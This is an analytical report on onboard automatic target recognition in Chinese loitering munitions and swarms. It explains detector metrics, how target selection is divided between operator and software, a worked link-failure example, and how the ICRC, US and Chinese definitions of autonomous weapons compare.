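# Onboard automatic target recognition in Chinese swarm munitions and loitering weapons

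## Loitering munitions, swarms and onboard target recognition

A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles over an area and destroys itself by diving onto a target. The Chinese name, 巡飞弹, means roughly "patrolling munition". Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects in sensor data and classifies them, for example as tanks or trucks, without human help. Chinese military institutes and arms companies are working to enable small drones and loitering munitions, alone or in groups, to find and recognise targets using onboard cameras and computers. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), want large numbers of drones. Wood and Kite (2025), in an overview for the US Army, attribute this partly to the war in Ukraine, which the PLA has studied closely.

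### The weapon and the swarm

The line between aircraft and missile was unclear from the start. The Kettering Bug, an early drone from the First World War, was designed to crash into its target. *Loitering Munitions In Focus*, by Dan Gettinger and Arthur Holland Michel for the Center for the Study of the Drone, cites this example and says that loitering munitions blur the line again.

Loitering munitions have more time to search than missiles do. An ordinary homing missile can look for a target only briefly and over a small area. Bode and Watts (2023) point out in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* that the operator of a loitering munition can launch it knowing only the area and the broad kind of target, and may not know when or where the attack will come. But the extra time also often lets the operator look again and call off the strike, which many missiles do not allow.

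Unlike a loitering munition, a reusable drone carries weapons and returns. James Page stresses this distinction in *Clear Warning* (2026), a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI. Their prices reflect the difference. Bode and Watts put the American Switchblade 300, a small loitering munition, at around $50,000. Some versions of the Reaper, a large reusable drone, cost about $32 million, and each Hellfire missile it fires costs about $140,000.

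Some loitering munitions can find their targets without a camera. Israel's Harpy, variants of which China has bought, searches for the radio emissions of air-defence radars. Many analysts think it can select and strike a radar with no human involvement after activation, though Bode and Watts could not establish whether any army uses it that way. A parked truck emits no such signal, so a person or a computer has to recognise it by its appearance. According to their makers, most loitering munitions require a person to at least approve the strike, an arrangement called "human in the loop" (人在回路).

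A swarm is a group of drones that share information and coordinate their actions through software. Munitions that are merely launched together are not a swarm, and Bode and Watts note that many of the "swarms" on the market fly by remote control or follow a preset program. Large numbers help an attacker even without coordination. Page writes that massed loitering munitions badly strained air defences in the 2026 war with Iran, and estimates put the cost of the interceptors at about 28 times that of the Shahed-136s they were meant to stop. Coordination also allows drones to tell each other what they see, divide an area between them and avoid hitting the same vehicle twice.

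Swarming also changes what the operator does. UNIDIR (2020), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, expected swarms to operate largely by themselves but under human direction, with commands that could take various forms. The Turkish company STM advertises its Kargu-2 for swarms of up to 20. One person can carefully study one video feed, perhaps a few, but hardly 20. Operators will therefore probably give broader orders, such as "search there for vehicles of this kind" instead of "strike that one".

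It is uncertain how soon armies will have real swarms. Ukrainian officials and industry representatives told the International Institute for Strategic Studies in 2024 that they did not expect autonomous swarms soon, according to the institute's *UAVs* (2026). However, Russian drones have reportedly carried Chinese-made modems that could link several drones in flight.

"Onboard" means that the computing happens on the drone or munition itself, not at a ground station. Sending video back for analysis takes time and needs a radio link, and both sides in Ukraine now jam such links on a large scale. Much of the military appeal of onboard software is that it keeps working when the link fails. But the operator can then no longer see the video or veto an attack, so control over the target becomes a practical problem.

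### How an image detector works

The target recognition software is usually an image detector. To build one, people first go through a large collection of pictures, draw a rectangle around every object of interest and label it with a class such as tank, truck or missile launcher. Engineers tend to call these labels the truth. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* calls them expert opinion, because they contain errors. In a heat image, for instance, a person may mistake a puff of smoke, or ground warmed by exhaust, for part of a vehicle.

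The next step is to train a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on a great many adjustable numbers. At first its boxes are nonsense. For each picture, the training program measures how far the network's boxes and names are from the human labels, then adjusts the numbers to reduce the error slightly. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. Developers then test the network on labelled pictures they kept out of training.

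Given a new picture, the trained network produces a list of boxes, each with a class name and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Most of the boxes are worthless, so the software drops those that score below a threshold. If the list reads "tank, 0.91", "truck, 0.64" and "tank, 0.22", a threshold of 0.5 leaves two boxes and one of 0.7 leaves one. A lower threshold keeps more real targets but also more false detections, such as sheds and tractors.

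A confidence score of 0.91 means a 91% chance that the object is a tank only if testing has shown that about 91% of objects with that score are tanks. An ordinary detector can assign only the classes it has learned. If the training data had no labelled ambulances, the detector will label an ambulance as a truck or some other class, or miss it.

A box that passes the threshold can become a nomination, which is the software's proposal of an object as a target before anyone has approved it. Some engineers use the term "aided target recognition" when a human makes the decision and the machine only reduces the workload. *Definitions and Performance Measures* counts most ATR systems as aided in this broad sense. The same detector can be used whether a human or the software makes the decision after the box appears.

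### Detection, classification and identification

Software detects a truck under some trees when it marks that an object is there, and classifies it when it names the type, such as "military truck". It identifies the truck when it establishes which particular object it is, or whose, for example that it is the enemy's command vehicle. Each step needs more information, and identification often needs information that the picture does not contain. Two armies may drive the same model of truck, and a command vehicle may differ from a supply truck by an antenna, or only by who is inside.

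Usage in the field is less consistent. Self, Miller and Dixon (2005), in *Acquisition Level Definitions and Observables For Human Targets*, set out four levels for the US Army. On their scale, determining that an object is a wheeled vehicle is classification, determining that it is a wheeled military personnel carrier is recognition, and naming the model, such as a T-80 tank, is identification. They add that none of these levels confirms whether the object is friendly or hostile. The definitions they were revising, from about 1992, had included allegiance in identification. An engineer can therefore truthfully report that a system "identifies" tanks even if it cannot tell friendly tanks from hostile ones.

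Yu (2022), in *Automatic Target Recognition from an Engineering Perspective*, a review from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, says that neither academics nor engineers have an agreed definition of ATR, or even of "recognition". Yu cites a six-level NATO scale that runs from detection to "fingerprints". *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives an example of fingerprinting in which the task is to find the particular car with the bombers in it, not just to spot cars. This is close to what "identification" means here.

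### Precision, recall and average precision

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes labeled by humans. A box counts as correct if it has the right class name and overlaps the labeled box enough, commonly by at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

Suppose a set of test pictures contains 10 tanks, and the software reports 12, of which 9 are right. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct, here 9 out of 12, or 75%. Recall is the share of the real targets that it finds, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. The other three detections are false alarms, perhaps triggered by a hot patch of ground or a gap between two trees, and the software missed one tank.

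Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold. If the 12 detections are ranked by confidence and the sixth, ninth and eleventh are wrong, a threshold that keeps only the top five gives a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. Keeping the top eight gives about 88% and 70%. Average precision (AP) summarizes the whole range by averaging precision over all levels of recall. In this example it is about 83%, with the tank that the software never found counting as zero. The mean of the APs for all classes, called mAP, can hide poor performance on one class. For example, an AP of 95% for tanks and 55% for trucks gives an mAP of 75%.

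The count also depends on choices that readers of the final score rarely see, and *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes two of them. Scorers may leave out targets that are out of range, mostly hidden or under camouflage netting. They also usually count the same vehicle in two pictures as two targets, so the "10 tanks" could be one tank photographed ten times. A recall of 90% therefore means that the software found 90% of the targets the testers considered fair, in the pictures they had.

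### Why small drones make it harder

Large detectors need powerful processors, and *A Compendium of Autonomous Navigation using Object Detection and Tracking* (2025) notes that more computing power requires a bigger battery and shortens flight time. Developers therefore shrink the software, which may make it less accurate. *A Review of UAV Vision Technologies for Intelligent Combat Scenarios* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, gives figures for well-known civilian detectors. One from 2015 processed 5 images a second with a mean average precision (mAP) of 73.2%, while one from 2016 processed 45 a second at 57.9%. Another from 2016 processed 58 a second at 73.9%, so better design can recover much of the accuracy lost to speed. Even so, the review lists onboard computing among the field's main unsolved problems.

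At a range of two kilometres, a camera with a 60-degree field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide covers a strip about 2,300 metres across. A seven-metre tank seen from the side spans about six pixels at that range and nearly sixty at 200 metres. The software therefore gets its most detailed view of the target late in the approach, when little time remains for a person to reject its identification.

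Movement also blurs the video, because a light airframe shakes and turns and the target may be driving. *UAV Video Deblurring via Motion-Aware Diffusion* (2026) treats blur as a neglected problem in detection from drones and proposes a method for deblurring the video first. The method takes longest on the frames with the most violent motion, where a delay presumably also does the most harm.

Thermal cameras work in the dark but show less detail. Parts of a vehicle at the same temperature as the ground can blend into it, and Miao and colleagues describe thermal images as having blurred edges and low contrast. They also say that very few aerial images of real battlefields are available for training, and that most collections show objects from a level angle rather than from above. The images used to train a model therefore differ from those it processes in use. Engineers call this difference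 domain shift, and it usually lowers accuracy.

### The organisations and the evidence

Three kinds of Chinese organisation do most of this work. The PLA has its own academies and universities, including the Academy of Military Sciences and the National University of Defense Technology, whose ATR laboratory was testing radar recognition of ships in 2001. State arms groups such as Norinco build and sell the weapons. Civilian universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences publish methods and image datasets. People move between these organisations. Yu, for example, now at Shanghai Jiao Tong, wrote a doctoral thesis on recognising ships by radar at the National University of Defense Technology in 1992.

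Outsiders want to know whether a person or the weapon picks the particular object that is struck. People choose the target type and search area before launch, but either a person or the munition could then select which of five trucks in that area to hit.

Hosford (2026), in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, considers China's civilian drone industry and research institutes a rich source of information on where its military technology is heading. Researchers publish test scores and reviews, state television broadcasts demonstrations, companies advertise at exhibitions, and similar weapons from other countries have left a record in combat. All of these sources are slanted. Companies want buyers, broadcasters choose what to film, and Yu admits that ATR testing is still immature. Even the wording changes with the audience, as the Chinese text of Yu's review calls ATR the core of making "unmanned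 systems" intelligent, while the English version says "weapon system".

The evidence that would settle the matter is mostly secret. It includes the software on weapons in service, the images used to train it, results from military trials, what the operator sees and for how long, and the orders that govern approval. Bode and Watts had the same problem when they catalogued 24 loitering munitions from China, Israel, Russia, the United States and elsewhere. In 2023 they found references to AI in only two, Russia's Lancet-3 and Turkey's Kargu-2, and they warned that gaps in the public data fundamentally limit what anyone can conclude about human control. Even examining a captured munition might not settle the matter, because users may be able to change whether it waits for a person's approval before they launch it.

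## How the choice of target is divided between operator and weapon

An attack with a loitering munition passes through eight stages: search, detection, classification, nomination, approval, lock-on, tracking and impact. Either a person or software can carry out nearly every stage, but some stages matter much more than others in determining which of them chooses the target. The operator chooses it if the munition searches by itself but waits for the operator to point at a truck, whereas the software chooses it if the operator flies the munition by hand until a detector takes over and steers it into a dive on the nearest truck.

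### From search to impact

Suppose someone in an army has decided to attack supply trucks and to look for them on a particular road behind the enemy's front. During the search, an operator may steer the munition and its camera by hand, or the munition may fly a pattern over an area the operator has drawn on a map. In a swarm, software may also divide the area among the munitions.

Detection and classification often happen together. An operator watching the video may notice a dark shape under trees and judge that it is a truck. An image detector does both in one step when it draws a box labeled "truck". But the operator may know things that no picture contains, for example that refugees are using the road this morning, or that friendly troops have captured several enemy trucks.

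When the software nominates targets, it may propose every detection above its confidence threshold or show the operator only the few with the highest scores. An operator who finds the target by eye doesn't need the software to nominate it.

Approval is the decision to attack the proposed object. A person making that decision can ask a superior, check other reports or let the munition circle for another look. If no person takes part, the only approval is a rule set before launch, such as "attack any truck inside this area".

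The operator's tap on a screen or the detector's output can start lock-on, when the seeker begins to follow one object in its image. Software then usually tracks the target and steers the munition, because a person working from delayed video would struggle to hit a moving truck. The operator can still watch and call off the attack. According to Bode and Watts, makers present most loitering munitions as having such an "abort/wave-off" function, which needs a working two-way radio link. Shortly before impact, an abort command has no effect because the munition is too close to turn away.

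### Three arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, called marking, the operator might see five trucks on the road in the video and tap the third. The munition then follows that truck until impact. The software only has to track one patch of the image and doesn't need to recognize it as a truck. The operator detects, classifies and selects the target, so if the third truck is an ambulance, the mistake is the operator's.

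In the approval arrangement, the software finds and nominates trucks, and the operator accepts or rejects them. Suppose the detector finds four of the five trucks and shows the operator the one with the highest score. The munition cannot strike a truck unless the operator accepts it, so a person still selects the object. But the software determines which truck the operator is asked about, and the operator may never consider the one the detector missed.

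How well an operator's approval works as a check depends on what the screen shows and how long the operator has to look. If 20 munitions each nominate one object a minute, one operator has three seconds to assess each object. Chinese engineers have described the operator as a limit on swarms, and one way to raise that limit is to request approval less often. Bode and Watts warn that sensor-based targeting may leave human control over particular strikes more nominal than meaningful.

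In the type-and-area arrangement, the operator enters "trucks", draws an area on the map, perhaps sets a time limit, and launches. The munition attacks the first truck that its detector scores above the threshold, or the one that scores highest. The operator may never see any of the five trucks. Which one is hit can depend on the munition's route, the light, or which trucks are parked under trees. Israel's Harpy works in much the same way if no one intervenes after launch, but it detects radar emissions instead of using images.

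The arrangements can be told apart by what happens if the operator does nothing after launch. The weapon does not strike under marking or approval, but it does under type-and-area, even if an operator is watching the video and could stop it. Engineers and lawyers often call such supervision "human on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop", meaning that a person can veto the strike but the software chooses the target.

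The same munition may be able to work in all three ways. "The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul", a July 2026 article on the American national security law website *Just Security*, gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril. The company has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", and it can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision on each target. The article concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends on its users' choices as well as its engineering. Film of an impact also looks the same under all three arrangements, so impact footage from a demonstration such as that of China's Atlas drone swarm cannot show which one was used.

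### How the last seconds can undo a choice

A choice made at lock-on holds only if the seeker is still following the same object at impact. Tracking software compares each new image with the object's recent appearance and searches near its predicted position. When a truck drives behind smoke or a building, the software must estimate where it will reappear. If a similar truck comes out there, the software may follow that one instead. Convoys are difficult to track because their vehicles look alike.

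Designers decide what the munition does if it loses the target an operator has marked, such as a truck. It can break off and circle, ask the operator to mark the truck again, or look for something similar nearby. With the last option, the munition searches a small area for a type of target, even though the operator marked one particular truck.

The radio link can also fail if it is jammed or a hill blocks the signal as the munition descends. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the link, according to Just Security. The operator has still chosen the target in that case, but can no longer call off the attack, even if children run up to the truck.

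Even a working link has a delay, because the video takes time to reach the screen, the operator takes time to react, and the command takes time to travel back. The operator therefore always approves a target using video that is already out of date.

In an invented example, a munition is 1,200 metres from a truck and closing at 40 metres per second, so it will hit in 30 seconds. Signals take half a second in each direction. The truck drives at 10 metres per second, and a similar truck follows 30 metres behind it.

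| Time (seconds) | Distance left | What happens | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 m | The camera takes a picture of both trucks | Nothing yet |
| 0.5 | 1,180 m | The picture reaches the screen | Look and decide |
| 2.5 | 1,100 m | The operator marks the front truck | Watch |
| 3 | 1,080 m | The mark arrives and the seeker locks on | Watch or abort |
| 14 | 640 m | The link fails | Nothing |
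| 18 | 480 m | The front truck goes behind a barn and stops | Nothing |
| 24 | 240 m | The rear truck passes it and comes out; the seeker follows the rear truck | Nothing |
| 30 | 0 m | The munition hits the rear truck | Nothing |

In the three seconds between the picture and the lock-on, the trucks moved 30 metres, so the rear truck reached the place where the operator had seen the front one. Software that applied the operator's mark to that place would have locked onto the wrong truck from the start. Developers can correct for this movement, and the table assumes that they did. But they cannot correct for an event during the delay that would have changed the operator's decision, such as a bus pulling up beside the truck.

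The operator could intervene for only 11 of the 27 seconds between lock-on and impact. An abort command had to leave at least 16.5 seconds before impact to arrive before the link failed. The newest picture on the screen was then half a second old, so the operator's last chance to abort relied on a picture taken 17 seconds before impact.

The camera's view of the trucks also improved after the link failed and the operator could no longer see it. With the same camera as in the earlier tank example, a seven-metre truck seen from the side spans about 10 pixels at 1,200 metres. It spans 18 pixels when the link fails and nearly 50 when the rear truck comes out from behind the barn. No one received the pictures that might have shown villagers sitting in the back of the rear truck.

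The operator selected only the front truck. The army might not care if both trucks carried ammunition, but the operator did not make that judgement about the rear one. Approval carries the same risk because it also hands one object to the tracker at lock-on. Under type-and-area, the operator makes no individual choice that could be undone, but a seeker that loses a truck behind a barn could still pick up a tractor.

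A 2012 U.S. Department of Defense policy required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if the link failed, they would not select and engage targets that no authorised operator had chosen. The corresponding passage in the 2023 version omits this requirement, but the newer policy does require weapons that cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area to break off or request further operator input. Neither rule would necessarily have saved the rear truck, because the software had no indication that it was attacking a new target.

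### How the ICRC, the United States and China draw the line

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates such a weapon, it strikes when its sensor readings match a general "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of military vehicle. The weapon may be simple and need not use AI. The ICRC includes mines and certain loitering munitions in this category.

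Under this definition, marking does not make a munition autonomous, because the ICRC expressly excludes weapons that are autonomous only in functions such as navigation or "locking on" to pre-defined targets. Approval does not make it autonomous either, as long as the munition cannot strike without the operator's consent, but type-and-area does. The ICRC's reason is close to the question of object selection: users of such weapons do not choose, and probably will not know, which particular person or object will trigger a strike. In a later position paper, the ICRC (2026) adds that users also cannot know exactly when or where the strike will happen.

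*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, uses a similar test. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets with no further action from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, time the firing and guide the weapon to the target, but the operator must still decide which targets to attack. Both marking and approval therefore count as semi-autonomous.

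Under the directive's definition of a target group, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a general class of targets or a particular model of tank is not. An operator who gives a munition only a target type and an area, such as "trucks in this area", has therefore not selected a target, and the munition is autonomous under the directive.

Munitions that lock on after launch still count as semi-autonomous if users rely on tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only targets the operator has selected. Suppose an observer watches three tanks in a farmyard, and the crew sends a munition that will switch on its seeker just before it arrives. The crew has chosen those tanks, although the software decides which one to hit. If the crew instead sends the same munition to search a whole valley, they have chosen only a description of a target, so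 the munition is classified differently even though its hardware and software are the same.

The word "intended" in the definition means that the department sorts weapons by purpose, so a semi-autonomous munition that switches to the wrong truck is still semi-autonomous. The department would class the result as an "unintended engagement", meaning force used against something that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. A munition's category therefore does not show how often it hits the target the operator chose.

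The directive allows autonomous weapons, but three senior officials must approve most new ones before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some supervised defensive weapons, such as those that protect bases from missile attacks.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. No revised text appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 definitions are still the ones to use for comparison. CSIS argues that they are too narrow because software elsewhere in the chain of attack may select the target before any drone detects it.

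China draws a different line. In *China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022)*, submitted to United Nations talks in Geneva, the government proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. Unacceptable systems have five basic characteristics:

- They carry enough lethal force.
- They work without human intervention or control throughout the task.
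- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond human expectations.

Acceptable systems may be highly autonomous but are always under human control. People can suspend them at any time, and they comply with the laws of war.

Weapons whose operator marks or approves each target easily fit China's acceptable category while the data link works, if they count as autonomous at all. So do weapons given only a target type and an area, if a supervisor can stop them. The scheme does not classify weapons by whether the operator or the software picks the target, so a munition can be acceptable even if software chose every object it struck.

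With no link, a type-and-area munition seems to fit neither the acceptable nor the unacceptable category. It does not qualify as acceptable, because nobody can suspend it. But it also lacks at least one of the five unacceptable characteristics, since an ordinary detector does not learn in flight. It arguably lacks a second, since it attacks only objects that it classifies as trucks. Read strictly, the requirement that a weapon can be suspended "at any time" would even exclude a marked munition once its link had failed. The paper leaves the details of regulation to each country, so China could presumably interpret the requirement more loosely.

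The paper makes the case for banning weapons that have all five characteristics. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), concludes that China would ban only weapons that have all five, which would allow a wide range of autonomous weapons. Mako finds that China kept this threshold through the 2025 talks. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted that November, neither repeats nor changes the distinction.

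| | Marking | Approval | Type-and-area |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Autonomous |
| U.S. Department of Defense | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous, unless tactics confine the seeker to targets an operator selected |
| China | Acceptable while a person can stop it | Acceptable while a person can stop it | Acceptable while a person can stop it; otherwise in neither category |

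States have tried to agree on one definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, provisionally covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. "Identify" presumably has a loose meaning here, because if it meant establishing whose truck it is, a munition that recognised only "truck" could fall outside the definition.

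The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a United Nations committee. But the wider meeting in November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 participating countries will keep talking until 2028.

### Is describing a target the same as selecting it?

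Some people would say that an operator who orders an attack on "tanks in this valley" has selected the target, because the operator decided what to attack, where and when, and the software only carried out the order. If every tank in the valley belongs to the enemy, it may make no legal or moral difference which one the munition hits. The ICRC maintains that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack.

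The American definition also lets software make part of the choice. If an operator selects a formation of ten tanks, the attack counts as semi-autonomous even though the software chooses which tank to hit. If scouts have just counted ten tanks in the valley, orders to attack "that formation" and "tanks in this valley" cover the same ten tanks, so it may seem arbitrary to call only the first a selection.

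When an operator chooses a formation, the targets are objects that somebody knows about. If the operator instead sets a target type and an area, anything there that the software judges to be of that type becomes a target. That includes a vehicle that arrives after launch, or a bulldozer that the software mistakes for a tank.

A list of specific targets can become only a description of a target type during the flight. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. According to the article, it is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. At 20 kilometres an hour, a tank could by then be almost seven kilometres away, somewhere in a circle of about 140 square kilometres. A munition that finds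 a tank there can identify it only by its appearance, and other tanks of the same model look identical.

The ICRC accepts that the human is responsible for the attack. In its view, the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, so that person must judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits, including on the type of target. A tank is a military objective by nature, but a farmer's truck becomes one only in certain circumstances, for example while it carries ammunition, and those circumstances can change after launch. An order to attack tanks is therefore much safer than an order to attack trucks, even if the detector identifies both equally accurately.

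Limits on type, area and time are still a form of human control. *Operationalising human control*, published by Grounded Curiosity, cites a 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that lists restrictions on the type of target among the controls that armies can combine. But the article also argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control while the weapon is in use. Setting a type and an area usefully narrows what the munition may hit, but does not determine which of five trucks it hits. "Selection" here therefore means the choice of the particular object.

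### The comparison with artillery

Artillery crews do not choose individual objects either. They often fire at map coordinates from an observer, and the shells hit whatever is there. If armies may do that, it seems odd to demand more from a munition that at least checks for a truck before it dives. A barrage can easily kill more bystanders than one small warhead, and a munition with a good detector might avoid hitting a bus that drives into the target area, which a shell cannot do.

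Directive 3000.09 excludes unguided munitions from its scope, but this does not answer the objection. A better reply is that the crew chooses a place and a time. The ICRC similarly contrasts autonomous weapons with those whose users apply force to a specific target at a specific time and location. A shell lands at or near the chosen point about a minute after firing, regardless of vehicles moving elsewhere. With a type-and-area munition, the place and time of the strike depend on where and when the weapon finds an object that matches the description.

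If the shells of a barrage fall within 200 metres of the aim point, they threaten about 0.13 square kilometres, which an observer can check just before the crew fires. A loitering munition's search area, if it is five kilometres on each side, covers 25 square kilometres, about 200 times as much, and the munition may circle there for half an hour. Nobody can keep all of that area checked for that long. The shells endanger everyone near the aim point, but the munition can also endanger people kilometres away if they are near something that looks like a truck.

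The munition is more like a mine than a shell in that a person puts it in place and the victim's arrival sets it off. The ICRC treats mines as simple autonomous weapons for this reason, but the American directive excludes them.

The reply is weaker when the search area and time are smaller. If an operator limits the munition to 300 metres of road for two minutes while an observer watches that stretch, people know about as much as they would before a barrage, and the detector may add some protection. An army that accepts the barrage has little reason to reject this attack. Even so, if five trucks are on that stretch, the software chooses which one the munition hits.

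## What Chinese technical reviews say about recognition and the operator

Chinese military engineers have written fairly openly about how they would like to divide an attack between operator and software. Much of this writing is in technical reviews, which survey other people's work and seldom report new tests. These reviews are useful for learning what their authors want recognition software to do and what they admit it cannot do yet, but they are poor evidence of what weapons in service do.

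The review that deals most directly with loitering munitions is *Development Status and Key Technology Analysis of Loitering Munition* (October 2025), by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues at the 28th Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence electronics company. They report that an operator still has to intervene in most cases, and they would like a munition that needs no operator.

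### Three generations of loitering munition

Zhang and colleagues sort the world's loitering munitions into three generations. Those of the 1980s, such as Israel's Harpy, sent back no live reconnaissance, and operators could not retarget them after launch. Between 2000 and 2015, munitions such as the American Switchblade and Israel's Harop gained digital links with a delay of under 1.5 seconds. Operators could watch the video and change the target while the link worked, but it was vulnerable to jamming. Since 2015, the Russian KUB-BLA and the Turkish Kargu have carried AI chips that perform more than four trillion operations a second. This generation combines several sensors to recognise targets and can work in swarms.

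Many analysts think the Harpy could already select a radar to attack on its own. The data link then let an operator choose the target. AI chips could now return that choice to the weapon, or only help the operator find trucks. Control over target selection has therefore not moved steadily from people to machines across these generations.

Zhang and colleagues write that munitions now recognise a target, assess the threat and decide to attack in milliseconds, down from minutes. That is too fast for a person to take part. But Zhang and colleagues also put the whole cycle, from reconnaissance to checking the damage, at up to three minutes, which is long enough for an operator to approve a target. They name no weapon or test for either figure.

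Some of Zhang and colleagues' other figures conflict with other sources. They give the CH-901, a Chinese munition, an endurance of two hours, while other published figures go no higher than one. They price the Switchblade 300 at $6,000, about an eighth of Bode and Watts's estimate. They also say the KUB-BLA has AI recognition and a 0.3-kilogram warhead. Yu, Li and colleagues (2023) list it with a 3-kilogram warhead and no AI in *光电成像末制导智能化技术研究与展望*, a Chinese review of weapons that use images to steer onto their targets. This disagreement matters because the KUB-BLA is one of only two examples Zhang and colleagues give of the AI generation.

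Both examples are foreign. Zhang and colleagues write that the Chinese army has the CH-901 and FH-901 in service, and that crews can launch dozens of munitions of the CM and Feidao ("flying knife") families together. They do not describe what the software on any of these weapons can recognise, and they give no precision or recall for any weapon. They report that "detection accuracy" has improved from 10 metres to 0.3 metres, but these figures are distances and do not measure how often software misidentifies objects.

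### What the software cannot yet do

Zhang and colleagues see notable progress in target recognition but think AI has limited ability to make its own decisions in complex surroundings. In 2024, Miao and colleagues at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences were less confident even about recognition. Early in their review they write that deep learning can recognise tanks, warships and missile launchers very accurately, but later they complain of insufficient accuracy, slow processing and poor performance on unfamiliar images. They describe intelligent vision for combat drones as still in "preliminary exploration".

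Both statements can be true if the software works well on the images developers have but poorly on wartime images. Miao and colleagues mention smoke, thunderstorms, sudden changes of light and objects shaped like the target. They add that most current research only adapts existing detectors to drone images.

Huang, Zhang and Weng (2025) describe the same habit as a Chinese strength in *Airborne electro-optical target recognition algorithms*, a review in a 2026 issue of *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica*. According to their table comparing Chinese work with foreign, mainly American, work, Chinese engineers excel at modifying existing models, adding their own parts to raise performance quickly on particular datasets. They also build small, efficient models and deploy them quickly. Foreign researchers more often invent new kinds of model and pay more attention to deliberate attempts to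 fool the software.

Many teams test their software on the same few datasets. If a team tries 30 modifications and publishes the one that raises mAP from 80% to 83%, part of the gain may come from quirks of the dataset, such as the camera height or the season, and may vanish in another valley in winter. The skill that Huang and colleagues praise can therefore raise scores without much improving performance in the field. They also admit that the human labels in Chinese data vary in quality, so software may be learning some of the labellers' mistakes.

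Ground targets are especially difficult to recognize. Huang and colleagues call the background on the ground extremely complex, compared with a mostly empty sky, and note that vehicles are often partly hidden or camouflaged. They suggest that software can use surroundings such as roads and military positions as clues. This should help on average, but it could also make the software more likely to mistake a farmer's truck for a military vehicle when it passes a gun position. Writing a year after Miao and colleagues, Huang and colleagues still concluded that recognition faces numerous challenges on complex battlefields.

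### The weapon these engineers want

Yu Junting (not the Yu of the Shanghai Jiao Tong review) and colleagues come from two PLA units and Northwestern Polytechnical University. They survey foreign missiles and guided bombs to draw lessons for Chinese ones. In 2023 they knew of no fully intelligent guided weapon in any country.

They expect such weapons to develop in three stages. At the functional stage, software takes over particular jobs, such as recognising targets, navigating or resisting jamming. At the individual stage, a weapon finds, recognises and attacks targets by itself instead of only serving the forces around it. At the group stage, weapons understand the purpose of an operation and divide the work among themselves.

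In a follow-up, *Review of intelligent technology in infrared imaging tracking systems*, Yu, Li and Xie (2025) divide the same path into five stages and place the field at the third. The first three stages all concern single functions, and the last two, the independent weapon and the cooperating group, are still to come. Of the 24 foreign missiles and bombs they list, they rate only three as "strong" in intelligence, and by their account none of the three had been in combat.

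An intelligent weapon in this sense can still have an operator. The 2023 review gives its top rating to both the American LRASM anti-ship missile and Israel's Sea Breaker. LRASM can navigate and attack without outside guidance, while Sea Breaker has a data link that lets a person make decisions during flight. The rating measures what the software can do, so a weapon rated "strong" may or may not require an operator's approval.

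The review treats target selection as an engineering problem. A missile that locks on after launch will probably have several targets in view, and Yu and colleagues call it an important challenge to make the missile automatically pick out and attack the most valuable or most threatening one. If there were five trucks on a road, the software would decide which one matters most, a judgement a commander normally makes.

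Yu and colleagues also want weapons that learn from the battlefield and "evolve" in use. China's 2022 paper to the United Nations had listed something similar, learning that expands a weapon's abilities beyond human expectations, as one of five marks of an unacceptable weapon. The two positions do not quite contradict each other, because Yu and colleagues do not ask for abilities that nobody expects, and China would apparently ban only weapons that have all five marks. But if a weapon changes what it recognises during a war, earlier tests would be a poor guide to what it will strike.

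Other military engineers take a broadly similar view. *Research on application technology of advanced photoelectric seeker*, by Chen, Ren and colleagues at the Southwest Institute of Technical Physics, lists automatic recognition and cooperation between munitions as features of an intelligent seeker.

### The operator as burden and safeguard

Zhang and colleagues list the "human in the loop" as a bottleneck, saying it prevents armies from using loitering munitions in large swarms and wastes the advantage of numbers. Ideally, they write, a munition would search for targets, separate friend from enemy and attack several targets by itself. This is the type-and-area arrangement, except that the software must also determine which army a truck belongs to. They propose onboard computing and deep learning for swarm control, but do not explain how a camera could tell two armies' identical trucks apart.

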